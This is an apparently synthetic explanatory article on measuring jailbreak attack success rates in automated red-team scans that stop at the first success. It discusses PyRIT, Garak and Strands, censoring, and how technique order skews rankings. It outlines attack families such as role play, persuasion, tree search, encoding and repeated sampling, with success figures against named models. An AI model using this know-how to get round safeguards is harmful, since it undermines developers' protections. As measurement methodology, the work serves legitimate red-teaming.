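# Estimating how well attack techniques work when red-team runs stop at the first success

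## What a scan that stops at the first success records

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI language models, it usually means trying to make a model comply with requests that its developer wants it to refuse. Software now does much of this work. An automated red-team scan takes a list of harmful requests, sends each one to the model under test (the *target*) in various disguises, and records which requests the target complies with.

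Each harmful request on the list is an *objective*. The disguises are attack techniques, also known as jailbreaks. A *technique family* is a group of techniques that share a mechanism, such as persuasion, iterative search or text encoding. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques*, a documentation page for its scanner, calls the technique the "how" of an attack and the objective the "what". One run of one technique against one objective is a *try*. A try can be a single message or a long conversation, up to the technique's query limit. A *judge*, usually another model but sometimes a person, then reads the target's response and decides whether the try succeeded.

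The usual score is the *attack success rate*, but sources disagree about what it counts. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* defines it as the percentage of all attacks that succeed. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula and lists comparing attack techniques among its uses. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published jailbreak rates generally give the share of objectives achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If a scan makes three tries at an objective and the third succeeds, the rate is one in three on the first definition and one in one on the second. Both definitions give a technique the same score if it runs exactly once on every objective, but the scores can differ when a scan stops early. Many scans try one technique after another on an objective and move on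 as soon as one works, so anyone using them to compare technique families has no results for the techniques that were skipped.

### How PyRIT runs an adaptive scan

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI, is an open-source framework from Microsoft. A scan, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*, has three ingredients: a scenario, which fixes what to test, a target, and a configuration that connects the two. Version 0.14, from mid-2026, offers both adaptive and static scenarios. (Microsoft released version 1.0.0 on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, so defaults may have changed since.)

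Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes an adaptive scenario that first sends every objective to the target as a plain request, with no attack technique, to get a baseline. For each objective, the tool then picks a technique, usually the one with the best record so far but occasionally a random one. It runs the technique, gets a verdict from the judge and stores the outcome. It keeps trying other techniques until one succeeds or it reaches a cap, which is three tries per objective by default.

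In a static scenario, no attack depends on the outcome of an earlier one. Microsoft's *Scenarios* explains that each selected attack runs against every objective, so the results cover every combination of technique and objective.

According to Microsoft, the number of tries grows in proportion to techniques × objectives in a static scenario and max_attempts × objectives in an adaptive one, where max_attempts is the cap. With ten techniques and 100 objectives, a static scan makes 1,000 tries. An adaptive scan with the default cap makes at most 300, and fewer whenever an early try succeeds. Adding an eleventh technique adds 100 tries to the static scan but doesn't change the adaptive scan's maximum. These formulas leave out the number of queries per try, which is far higher for a technique that holds a ten-turn conversation than for one that sends a single message.

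Microsoft publishes the full record of one real run on seven objectives concerning hate and violence. The settings allowed five tries per objective, but only two techniques appear in the record, one built on role play and one called "context compliance". Six objectives had their first success on the second try, and both techniques failed on the seventh. Role play succeeded in five of its seven tries and context compliance in one of seven.

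The summary that PyRIT prints above this trail gives an overall success rate of 46%. This matches the rate from pooling every row in the results: seven plain requests with one success, 14 tries with six, and seven summary rows, one for each objective, with six again. That makes 13 successes in 28 rows, with every win by a technique counted twice. By comparison, six of the seven objectives were won (86%), and six of the 14 tries succeeded (43%). Readers of such a printout do better to count from the individual tries than to use the headline rate.

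### The log and its gaps

By luck, the seven-objective run has no holes. There were two techniques, every win came at the second step, and so both techniques met every objective. A less tidy case is needed to see what stopping does, and an invented scan will serve from here on. It has 100 objectives and two technique families, A (persuasion) and B (text encoding), with one technique standing for each. The scan tries A first and turns to B if A does not succeed. Five of the 100 objectives might look like this:

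| Objective | Step | Technique | Outcome | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | A | success | objective won |
| 17 | – | B | MISSING | never tried, because A had won |
| 42 | 1 | A | failure | A's query budget used up |
| 42 | 2 | B | success | objective won |
| 63 | 1 | A | failure | A's query budget used up |
| 63 | – | B | MISSING | never reached, because the scan's money ran out |
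| 88 | 1 | A | MISSING | connection to the target broke |
| 88 | 2 | B | success | objective won |
| 91 | 1 | A | failure | A's query budget used up |
| 91 | 2 | B | failure | B's query budget used up |

A real log would not include the two rows without a step number, because those techniques never ran. They are included here to show the gaps. Five objectives and two techniques give ten cells, and three of them have no verdict, each for a different reason.

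The scan did not try B on objective 17 because A had already succeeded. B has no result there only because of the stopping rule, and the scan tries B on fewer objectives when A succeeds on more of them.

The scan never tried B on objective 63 because it ran out of resources, not because another technique had succeeded. In PyRIT, the cap on tries has the same effect. With ten techniques and a cap of three, an objective that withstands all three tries leaves seven techniques untested. But a short list of failures doesn't always mean that the cap ended the tries. In the seven-objective run, the cap was five, and the objective that withstood every try had only two because no other techniques were available, so no results were missing. Readers can't distinguish these two situations from a log that contains the tries but not the cap and the list of available techniques.

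On objective 88, A began to run, but the attempt broke off before anyone could tell whether it would have worked. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation of an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI agents, classes such an attempt as neither a breach nor a defence and leaves it out of the success rate. PyRIT's default rule is to continue to the next technique after an error, according to Microsoft's *Sequential Attack (Compound)*. That is sensible if the aim is to win the objective, but it means that B won objective 88 without a fair attempt by A. PyRIT's logs can also mislead, because a "completed" attack is one whose execution finished, whether or not it achieved anything, according to Microsoft's *pyrit scenario*. Akka's *Adaptive attacks* describes a driver that stores a distinct outcome for each way a run can end, including success, the turn limit, an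 exhausted budget and an exception in the target. The last column of the table gives this information, without which all three gaps would look alike.

Early stopping can also happen inside a single try. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes a technique in the Strands toolkit that sends five templates in sequence and stops at the first that breaches the target. The cell for that technique is complete, since the technique as a whole was tried. But any templates after the first success are never sent, so we can't rank the five from the log, just as we can't rank A and B on objective 17.

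Statisticians call this kind of incompleteness *censoring*, which means that observation ends before anyone has seen whether the event of interest happens. In the textbook form, right-censoring, a study ends before the event has happened. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, followed language-model agents for up to 20 steps, waiting for each to take a particular action, and treated any agent that had not taken it by then as right-censored at step 20. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly treats the number of the first successful strategy in a red-team scan as a waiting time, which it sets to infinity when nothing succeeds within the budget.

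Whether an objective is censored depends on the event being studied. If the event is the first success by any technique, objectives 17 and 42 are fully observed, with successes at steps 1 and 2, while objectives 63 and 91 are censored after one and two tries. If the event is a success by B, objective 91 is fully observed because B ran and failed, but objective 17 is censored because the run stopped at A's success before B was tried. The same log can therefore be nearly complete for estimating how soon any technique succeeds, yet lack much of the data needed to estimate how well B works.

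### Sensible for finding, costly for comparing

Stopping at the first success makes sense when the goal is to find examples of bad behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from red teaming that produces measurements. Once A has drawn a harmful answer to objective 17, that one success is enough to show the developer that the target can produce it, and the remaining budget is better spent on objectives that no technique has achieved yet. An adaptive scan does this, so it can cover far more objectives than a full grid on the same budget.

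Stopping at the first success has a drawback even for a developer who only wants to repair the model. A fix that blocks A on objective 17 may leave the model vulnerable to B, and the log does not show this because the scan stopped before trying B. Rescanning after the fix is an easy remedy, since the new scan will go past A and reach B. Strands Agents already recommends rerunning the breached cases after every change.

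Stopping at the first success does much more damage to comparisons between techniques, because it leaves empty the cells needed to make them. The sample report in the Strands documentation can illustrate this because it comes from a tool that runs every technique on every case, here two techniques on three cases. Crescendo, which escalates a conversation gradually, breached one case. GOAT, in which an attacking model chooses from a menu of methods at each turn, breached all three. If the tool had run Crescendo first and stopped at the first success, the log would lack one cell, GOAT's success on the case Crescendo had breached. With the same target and techniques but GOAT first, the log would lack all three Crescendo cells, so Crescendo would not appear in it at all.

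The empty cells also aren't random. In the invented scan, leaving aside broken tries and the budget, B isn't tried on exactly the objectives where A succeeded. If some objectives are easier than others for any technique, the easy ones are those B isn't tried on.

A static scenario avoids the problem but requires the full number of attempts. PyRIT also has an intermediate setting for a fixed sequence of techniques. Its default policy stops at the first success, while the policy Microsoft calls EXHAUSTIVE runs every technique in the sequence even after one succeeds, which the documentation describes as "useful for evaluation sweeps". Whoever plans a scan can therefore choose between finding a successful attack and comparing techniques, but someone who inherits a finished log is limited to the policy already used.

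### When the log keeps only the winners

What someone can estimate from such a scan depends first on whether the log includes the failed attempts. Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, writes both a full report and a separate hit log. Garak's *Reporting* describes the full report as having an entry for each attempt, with a code for whether the attempt was sent, answered and evaluated. The hit log holds only the attempts scored as successful. NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* says the hit log is a subset of the report and exists only if the audit found vulnerabilities.

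People often pass on the hit log, which is shorter than the full report. DefectDojo, a platform where security teams collect findings from many scanners, imports the hit log, and its *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* tells users to upload that file rather than the report. DefectDojo then merges repeated hits of the same kind into one finding with a count. This is reasonable for a list of things to fix, because a failed attack is not a finding.

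A log that keeps only successful tries lacks the denominators needed to compare techniques. For PyRIT's seven-objective run, such a log would reduce 14 tries to six lines: five wins for role play and one for context compliance. It would omit the objective that withstood both techniques, so the same six lines could come from a run with seven objectives or 700. It would also omit how many chances each technique had. Context compliance had seven chances and won one, a rate of 14%. If role play had gone first on every objective and each technique had received the same responses, role play would still have won five, and context compliance would have won one of the remaining two, a rate of 50%. The winners-only log would be the same in both cases, apart from the order of its lines.

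The failed tries also carry information about the objectives themselves. When A fails on an objective and B then succeeds, the record shows that B can do something A could not do on that occasion. Without the record of A's failure, B's win on objective 42 looks the same as a win on an objective A never tried. Objective 88 is close to that second case, because A's try broke off, but a list of winners records both objectives simply as wins for B.

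A log with a line for every objective can still lose much of what happened on each try. Microsoft's *Compound Attacks* describes a sequence of two techniques in which the first try ended as "failure" and the second as "undetermined". The summary row for the objective is marked "failure", as though both techniques had been tested and had failed. PyRIT also keeps each try in its own row beneath the summary, so a careful user can still tell the two outcomes apart. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems in comparing success rates are often infeasible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data at a very granular level, and they ran new experiments because the existing logs were inadequate.

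## How the order of techniques changes their scores

A technique's score depends on whether it ran first or second, so even a log with no broken or missing attempts can rank techniques wrongly. The invented scan can show how large this effect is if we make some assumptions about its 100 objectives.

Suppose 50 of the objectives are easy and 50 are hard. On each easy objective, A has a 60% chance of success and B has an 80% chance, and the two outcomes are independent. On the hard objectives neither technique ever succeeds. Run alone on all 100 objectives, A would win 30 on average and B would win 40. These are their *stand-alone success rates*, the share of all objectives on which each would succeed if it were the only technique tried. By this measure B is the better technique. (All counts in this example are expected counts, meaning averages over many repeats of the scan.)

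### One scan in two orders

If the scan starts with A, A runs on all 100 objectives and succeeds on 30. B then runs on the other 70, of which 20 are easy and 50 are hard, and succeeds on 80% of the easy ones, or 16. If the scan starts with B, B succeeds on 40. A then runs on the other 60, of which 10 are easy, and succeeds on 6 of those 10.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins per try | 30 of 100 (30%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
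| B's wins per try | 16 of 70 (23%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| A's share of first successes | 65% | 13% |
| B's share of first successes | 35% | 87% |
| Objectives won | 46 | 46 |
| Tries made | 170 | 160 |

The table gives the two scores people usually compute from such a log. A technique's *share of first successes* is the fraction of all recorded successes that came from it. Its *wins per try* is its number of successes divided by the number of objectives on which it ran. Microsoft's sample code for adaptive scans prints wins per try in a column headed "wins / picks".

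With A first, both scores wrongly rank A above B. The share of first successes is unfair to B because B was never tried on 30 of the objectives. Wins per try still puts B behind, at 23% to A's 30%, even though it counts only the tries B got. With B first, both scores rank the techniques correctly but exaggerate the gap. B has four times A's wins per try, although its stand-alone rate is only a third higher.

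The technique that goes first runs on every objective, so its wins per try equal its stand-alone rate. Only the second technique's figure differs from its stand-alone rate. When B goes second, its figure drops from 40% to 23% because A has already succeeded on more than half of the easy objectives, and B never runs on those.

The total is 46 in either order only because the scan allows two tries per objective. With a cap of one try, the scan would succeed on 30 objectives using A and 40 using B. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats red teaming with a fixed set of attacks as an ordering problem, in which a scheduler has a limited number of attempts and knows each attack's historical success rate. A team that took those rates from the A-first log would put A first again and, with a cap of one try, would succeed on ten fewer objectives than if it had put B first.

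### Overlap decides who gets the credit

On average, if both techniques ran, both would succeed on 24 of the 100 objectives, only A would succeed on 6, and only B would succeed on 16. In either order, A is credited with its 6 and B with its 16, and whichever runs first is also credited with the 24.

This gives a test for when the order can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weaker technique would win *a* objectives if run by itself and the stronger would win *b*, with *c* objectives in both sets. If the weaker technique goes first, it scores *a* first successes and the stronger scores *b* − *c*, so the weaker scores higher whenever *c* is greater than *b* − *a*. In the example, the overlap is 24, and anything above ten is enough.

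The ranking by wins per try takes more overlap to reverse. B has 70 tries in the A-first scan, so it needs 21 wins to match A's 30%. It falls short only if the overlap is more than 19.

The overlap can't be larger than the weaker technique's own total, *a*. So the weaker technique can take the larger share of first successes only if *b* − *a* is less than *a*, which means it has more than half as many stand-alone successes as the stronger one. If the stronger technique has more than twice as many stand-alone successes as the weaker one, it takes the larger share in either order, although the size of the gap can still change.

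Finding the overlap between two techniques requires their outcomes on each objective, not just their stand-alone rates. If A succeeds on 30% of objectives and B on 40%, and their successes are independent, then both should succeed on 12%, and a scan with both should succeed on 58%. The example scan succeeds on only 46%, because all of the successes fall on the same 50 easy objectives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly warns that averaging success probabilities across requests generally gives a different result from applying a formula to their average.

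All of this assumes that a failed try by A doesn't change B's chances. When an earlier try affects the outcome of a later one, the effect is called *carry-over*. It could happen, for instance, if both techniques ran in the same conversation and A's messages were still there when the target received B's. The rearrangements of real data below assume no carry-over. They also assume that outcomes are fixed, so that a technique that succeeded on an objective would have succeeded on it at any step. Language models can answer the same message differently, so an actual rerun would not match these figures exactly.

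### PyRIT's seven objectives in other orders

Microsoft's published run covers only seven objectives, but both techniques ran on every one, so we can calculate exactly how each would have scored in either order. The target was a deployment of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the scores themselves are of little interest for current models.

Context compliance went first on six of the objectives and failed on all six. Role play then succeeded on five of them. On the remaining objective, role play went first and failed, and context compliance then succeeded. Since no first try succeeded, both techniques were tried on every objective, so the scores from the run are their stand-alone success rates on these objectives.

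| Order | Context compliance | Role play | Tries made |
|---|---|---|---|
| As run | 1 of 7 (14%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 14 |
| Role play always first | 1 of 2 (50%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 9 |
| Context compliance always first | 1 of 7 (14%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 13 |

If role play always ran first, context compliance would score 50%, more than three times its stand-alone rate. That score would be based on two tries, which readers couldn't tell from the percentage alone.

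Going second raises a technique's wins per try here, whereas it lowered B's in the invented example. The two PyRIT techniques never succeeded on the same objective, so the one that goes second keeps all its wins and skips only objectives on which it would have failed. For the same reason, each technique's share of first successes is the same in every order, with role play always having five of the six. A reader who knows only that a technique ran second therefore can't tell whether its wins per try are too high or too low.

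Scores also depend on whether a tool stops after a successful baseline request. PyRIT continues to the techniques even if the plain request works. This happened on one objective, which was also the only one where context compliance succeeded. If the scan had treated the plain request as the first step in the order and stopped when it worked, context compliance would have had no successes in six tries. Role play would have had five in six, because one of its two failures was on that objective.

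### A reversal in measured data

The PyRIT techniques had no overlap, but seven objectives are too few to show whether this is typical. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran each of three versions of one iterative attack on all 100 harmful requests in a set. In this attack, a second model rewrites the request in response to the target's refusals. One version tells the second model to use role play, another a logical appeal, and the third an endorsement by an authority. The results include the *union*, the share of requests that at least one version succeeded on.

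| Target and number of rounds | Role play | Logical appeal | Authority | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, one round | 19% | 17% | 24% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, three rounds | 53% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one round | 28% | 31% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three rounds | 61% | 64% | 75% | 93% |

Authority is the strongest version in every row, but running it second in a scan that stops at the first success can put it well behind in first successes. If such a scan of Mistral-7B, with three rounds per try, ran the logical appeal first, the logical appeal would succeed on 55 requests. All three versions together succeeded on only 88, so authority could add at most 33. This limit follows from the published totals, regardless of which requests each version succeeded on. The same order on Qwen3-0.6B would give the logical appeal 64 first successes and authority at most 29.

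The published totals don't show which technique would have more wins per try. On Mistral-7B, the logical appeal would score 55%. Authority would run on the 45 remaining requests and win between 14 and 33 of them, or 31% to 73%, so it could score higher or lower than the logical appeal.

There is some reason to expect the higher end. If the three versions succeeded independently and every request were equally hard, at least one version would succeed on about 93% of requests after three rounds on Mistral-7B. The measured figure is 88%, and after one round the two figures are almost the same, 49% and 48%. Requests in this data differ less in difficulty than the objectives in the invented scan, half of which are impossible. When difficulty varies little, wins per try stays fairly close to the stand-alone rate, but the techniques' shares of first successes can still reverse because the technique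 tried first is credited with every success that another technique could also have achieved.

The overlap also grows as the attack gets stronger. After one round on Mistral-7B, the three versions had 60 successes on 48 requests, so most of those requests had only one success. After three rounds, they had 177 successes on 88 requests, about two per request. With one round, a reversal between the logical appeal and authority is possible but not certain. These are small open models, and the three versions belong to one family, so the overlap may be quite different for unrelated techniques against a stronger target.

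### Tree search and persuasion against Fable 5.1

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), has much larger numbers on a more recent model. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The newest, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September 2026, about three months after Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic has since released a newer version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the results don't cover its latest model.

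The study ran two technique families against all three models. In *tree search*, an attacking model writes several candidate messages, scores the target's replies, and develops only the promising candidates. In *one-shot persuasion*, the attacking model rewrites the request once with a persuasion strategy, without feedback from the target. The study ran each family on all 7,826 requests, regardless of whether the other had succeeded, so each success rate is a stand-alone rate. Against Fable 5.1, tree search succeeded on 685 requests (8.8%) and persuasion on 597 (7.6%). These counts depend on the study's panel of judges and on how often the model answered at all.

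This study's figures should not be mixed with those from an earlier version. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the notice for the June version, gives a rate of 11.5% for the strongest search attack on Opus 4.8, as judged by a majority vote of three judges. The revised study requires four of five judges to agree, and its highest rate for Opus 4.8 is 8.5%.

Let *c* be the number of requests on which both tree search and persuasion succeeded against Fable 5.1. A scan that stopped at the first success would have recorded only one success for each of these requests. Together, the two families succeeded on 685 + 597 − *c* = 1,282 − *c* requests. The study's published totals don't include *c*, but it must be between 0, if the families never succeeded on the same request, and 597, if tree search succeeded on every request that persuasion did.

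If tree search goes first, it keeps all 685 of its wins. Its share of first successes is 685 divided by 1,282 − *c*, which ranges from 53% with no overlap to 100% with complete overlap. If it goes second, it keeps only 685 − *c* wins. Its share then falls from 53% with no overlap to 13% with complete overlap, where it gets 88 of the 685 first successes. With complete overlap, tree search could therefore appear responsible for every success in the scan or for about one in eight, depending only on the order.

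The study's counts for each category narrow the ranges a little. Within a category, the overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two families' totals. In criminal and economic harms, for example, persuasion won 160 requests and tree search won 115, so at least 45 of persuasion's wins there can't be shared. Adding the smaller totals from all ten categories gives a maximum overlap of 550 instead of 597. Tree search's share is then 53% to 94% if it goes first and 18% to 53% if it goes second.

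The order matters less for the other two models. The table gives the ranges for all three models before any narrowing by category.

| Target | Tree search wins | Persuasion wins | Tree search's share if first | Tree search's share if second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 667 | 235 | 74–100% | 65–74% |
| Fable 5 | 393 | 33 | 92–100% | 92% |
| Fable 5.1 | 685 | 597 | 53–100% | 13–53% |

Against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, tree search succeeded on more than twice as many requests as persuasion, so it would have the larger share of successes in either order. Against Fable 5.1, the two are close, and the order could determine which one looks stronger. Stopping at the first success is therefore most likely to distort comparisons between techniques of similar strength, where readers most need accurate scores.

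Whether the order reverses the ranking depends on how many requests both families would win. Trying persuasion first would give it the larger share of first successes if the families had at least 89 wins in common, and also more wins per try if they had at least 134. If each family's wins were spread independently over the 7,826 requests, only about 52 would coincide. But each family won more than 10% of requests in ethical and social harms and only about 1% in cybersecurity. Allowing for such differences between categories raises the expected overlap to a little over 60. Requests within a category also differ in difficulty, which would raise it further, so an overlap of 89 is quite plausible, though the published counts can't confirm it.

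Persuasion needs far fewer messages per request than tree search, so a team that wanted to find failures in Fable 5.1 efficiently might well try it first. If the team then used the log to compare the two families, it would credit tree search only with successes on requests where persuasion had failed. With tree search first, persuasion would account for between 6% and 47% of first successes, and a reader of the log could easily miss one of Franco's main findings, that a single persuasive message worked almost as well against this model as a full search.

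## Choosing which kind of effectiveness to estimate

When the invented scan starts with A, A's 30 wins give its stand-alone success rate, but B's 16 wins count only its successes where A failed. These two figures don't show that A is stronger, because they compare what A does alone with what B adds to the pair. Which figures to compare depends on the decision the team has to make.

### Four quantities and the decisions they serve

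A team that asks which family is stronger against a target needs the stand-alone success rates. If it already runs some techniques and is considering another, it needs the *added success rate*, the share of all objectives that the new technique would win after the existing ones have failed. The share of first successes helps predict what a scan with a particular schedule will report, for example when a manager must assign reviewers to each family's successes. A team with little money needs the number of objectives each technique wins for a given amount of effort.

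In the invented scan, we can measure effort in *queries*, where a query is one message sent to the target. Suppose that each try takes five queries with A and 20 with B, whether or not it succeeds.

| Quantity | Decision | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone success rate | Which family is stronger | 30% | 40% |
| Added success rate | Which family to add to an existing suite | 6 points on top of B | 16 points on top of A |
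| Share of first successes | What to expect in the scan's results | 65% with A first, 13% with B first | 35% with A first, 87% with B first |
| Wins per 100 queries, running alone | Which family to run on a small budget | 6 | 2 |

B ranks higher than A on the first two quantities but lower on the last. Which of them has the larger share of first successes depends on the schedule, so that share means little unless it is reported with the schedule.

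With only two families, stand-alone and added rates always give the same ranking, because both added rates exclude the same 24 shared objectives. In a larger suite, the two rankings can differ. Suppose the team already runs another text-encoding technique, which wins 36 of the 40 objectives that B would win and no others. B adds only four objectives, while A adds at least the six that B can't win, so A is the better addition even though B is stronger alone.

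Organisers of competitions between problem-solving programs have dealt with the same issue. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) describes contests that rank each program by its marginal contribution, which is how much worse the whole collection performs without it. This can credit programs that look weak in an ordinary ranking. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) applies the same measure to privacy attacks. The measure can mislead when a collection contains near-duplicates. If a suite held two copies of B, each would contribute nothing given the other, but removing both would lose everything that B wins. Marginal contributions can therefore guide the removal of one technique, but not of several at once.

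Added rates can differ widely between targets even when stand-alone rates are similar. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. On two of their targets, only two levels of scrambling ever worked.

| Target | Stronger level alone | Weaker level alone | Both levels | Added by the weaker level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
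| Qwen3-0.6B | 83% | 12% | 85% | 2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 16% | 43% | 12 points |

A team could drop the weaker level against Qwen at almost no loss. Against Llama, it would lose more than a quarter of the requests that the attack can win. (Each level's figure combines six settings.)

### Other successes left in place or prevented

Medical statisticians would call A's success a *competing event* for B. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that rules out the event being studied. A patient who dies of heart disease, for instance, can't later die of prostate cancer. Similarly, once A has succeeded on objective 17 and the scan has moved on, B can't succeed on it.

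Young and colleagues distinguish two risks of dying from prostate cancer that researchers might want to know. One is the risk with all other causes of death left in place, and the other is the risk if those other deaths were prevented. For B in the A-first scan, the corresponding figures are 16% with A's successes left in place and 40% with them prevented.

The 16% is a share of all 100 objectives. *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events* explains the equivalent rule for a dementia trial, where people who die before developing dementia count in the denominator but never in the numerator. B's wins per try, 16 of 70, leaves out the objectives that A won, so it matches neither risk.

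The choice between the two risks also affects conclusions about what a treatment does. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. If deaths from other causes can still occur, the drug appears to protect against death from prostate cancer, since nobody lives long enough to die of it. They call this comparison the *total effect*. They call it a *direct effect* when the comparison assumes that deaths from other causes are prevented.

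They also estimate both effects from a real trial, in which 125 prostate cancer patients received high-dose oestrogen and 127 received a placebo. With deaths from other causes left in place, the five-year risk of death from prostate cancer was 0.76 to 0.78 times as high with oestrogen as with placebo, depending on the statistical method. With those other deaths prevented, the ratio was 0.91 to 0.98. Patients on oestrogen also had a higher estimated risk of dying from other causes, which may explain much of the apparent protection. The confidence intervals include no effect, so the trial is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about oestrogen.

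A developer can run into the same problem after repairing a model. Suppose a patch blocks A completely and leaves B unaffected. In an A-first scan, B had the first success on 16 objectives before the patch and has it on 40 afterwards. The total effect of the patch on B's first successes is an increase of 24, but the direct effect is zero. A developer who looked only at first successes might wrongly conclude that the patch made the model more vulnerable to text encoding.

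In medicine, the risk of an outcome if competing events were prevented is often hard to interpret, because nobody can prevent all deaths from other causes. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the same objection. Preventing a competing event may be unrealistic even when it is possible. Young and colleagues give the example of infections caught in hospital, where discharge is a competing event. A hospital could delay some discharges, but it would be very unlikely to keep every recovered patient from leaving.

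A red-team scan is much easier to change. Only a software setting stops B from running after A succeeds, and the operator can change it so that the scan continues, as it does under PyRIT's exhaustive policy. The team can therefore measure B's 40% directly.

"Prevented" could still mean either that the scan runs A and then B regardless of A's result, or that it leaves A out. The stand-alone rate refers to B without A. Both designs give the same answer if there is no carry-over from A to B. That is more plausible if every try starts a new conversation and the provider doesn't restrict the account because of A's messages.

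In a finished log, B has no result on objective 17 because A had already succeeded there, and this gap doesn't matter for counting first successes. But estimating B's stand-alone rate from the log requires assuming that the objectives where A succeeded are no easier or harder for B than similar objectives where A failed. The invented scan violates this assumption if the log doesn't show which objectives are easy.

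### Rates that allow different numbers of chances

Even two stand-alone rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates some underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be unfair no matter how many patients were included.

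Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. One attack varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. It collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Its success rate was 89%. The other attack spent 500 steps refining text to add to the request, but the judge evaluated only one response to the final version. Its success rate was 31%.

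The number of chances alone could produce a gap of this size. If each response independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a request that the target fulfils once in 100 responses on average, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The first attack may be the better one, but we can't tell from the published rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second attack a comparable number of chances by judging responses to 392 of the 500 versions it produced.

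They also repeated the first attack on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting. With 49 responses, it rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. The added randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a small chance, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 responses.

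The average success rate on single responses isn't enough to predict how many objectives a technique will succeed on when it gets several responses per objective. Suppose two techniques each succeed on 20% of single responses. The first always works on 20 of 100 objectives and never works on the other 80, so it still succeeds on only 20 with ten responses per objective. The second has a 20% chance on each response for every objective, so with ten responses per objective it succeeds at least once on about 89.

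Sending the plain request repeatedly can therefore be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with high randomness, and succeeded on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for one plain response per request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak techniques with about 50 chances each. The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, because the judges were not identical and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Still, they are close enough that the best technique may have added little to the effect of repetition.

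In the invented scan, technique B succeeded on 40% of objectives with 20 queries per objective, and technique A succeeded on 30% with five. The team can fairly use these rates to choose between the techniques as it normally runs them, but B's lead may come from its extra queries. If A ran four times on each objective, with an independent 60% chance of success on the easy ones each time, it would also use 20 queries per objective and would succeed on about 49 objectives.

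### Measuring success against effort

If each technique runs alone and gets one try per objective, A achieves its 30 objectives after 500 queries, while B needs 1,500 queries to reach 30 and 2,000 to reach 40. A is therefore better for budgets below 1,500 queries, and B is better for budgets above that.

The unit of effort can also change which order seems to take less effort. Starting with A takes 170 tries and starting with B takes 160, so a team that counts tries would start with B. But the A-first scan uses 1,900 queries (500 for A and 1,400 for B), while the B-first scan uses 2,300. When the team can reach the target model only through messages, queries to the target are a sensible default unit, provided the count includes failed tries. This count leaves out the work done by attacking models and judges, which can be considerable.

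*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in arithmetic operations, which includes work that a query count leaves out. The paper tests three attacks on open models, with 200 harmful requests in the main experiments and at most ten queries per request. The first attack applies a randomly chosen template to the request. The second has another model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses the target's internal calculations to search for text to add to the request. At each step, the third attack tries 128 candidates inside the target, but this counts as one query.

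All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request against the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. To succeed on half the requests, the template attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion operations per request, the rewriting attack 11.2 trillion and the internal search 59.3 trillion. The attacks had identical success rates at ten queries, so comparing only those rates would miss the sixfold difference in computation.

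Ehghaghi and colleagues show this difference with *risk-compute curves*, which have one point for each query limit. The vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within the limit, and the horizontal axis shows the average number of operations spent per request. If a curve rises steeply near the left edge, the attack succeeds with few operations.

The most successful attack doesn't always need the least computation. On a later version of Tulu 3, which had gone through two stages of further training, the rewriting attack succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries and the template attack on 67%. But the rewriting attack took 79.9 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, nearly twice the template attack's 40.9 trillion. A team with little computing power would do better with templates, at least up to a 50% success rate.

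Early stopping affects the horizontal axis of these curves. Each request adds to the cost only until its first success, but the average includes all requests:

average cost at limit *L* = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all *N* requests, of the cost of queries 1 to min(*L*, first successful query)

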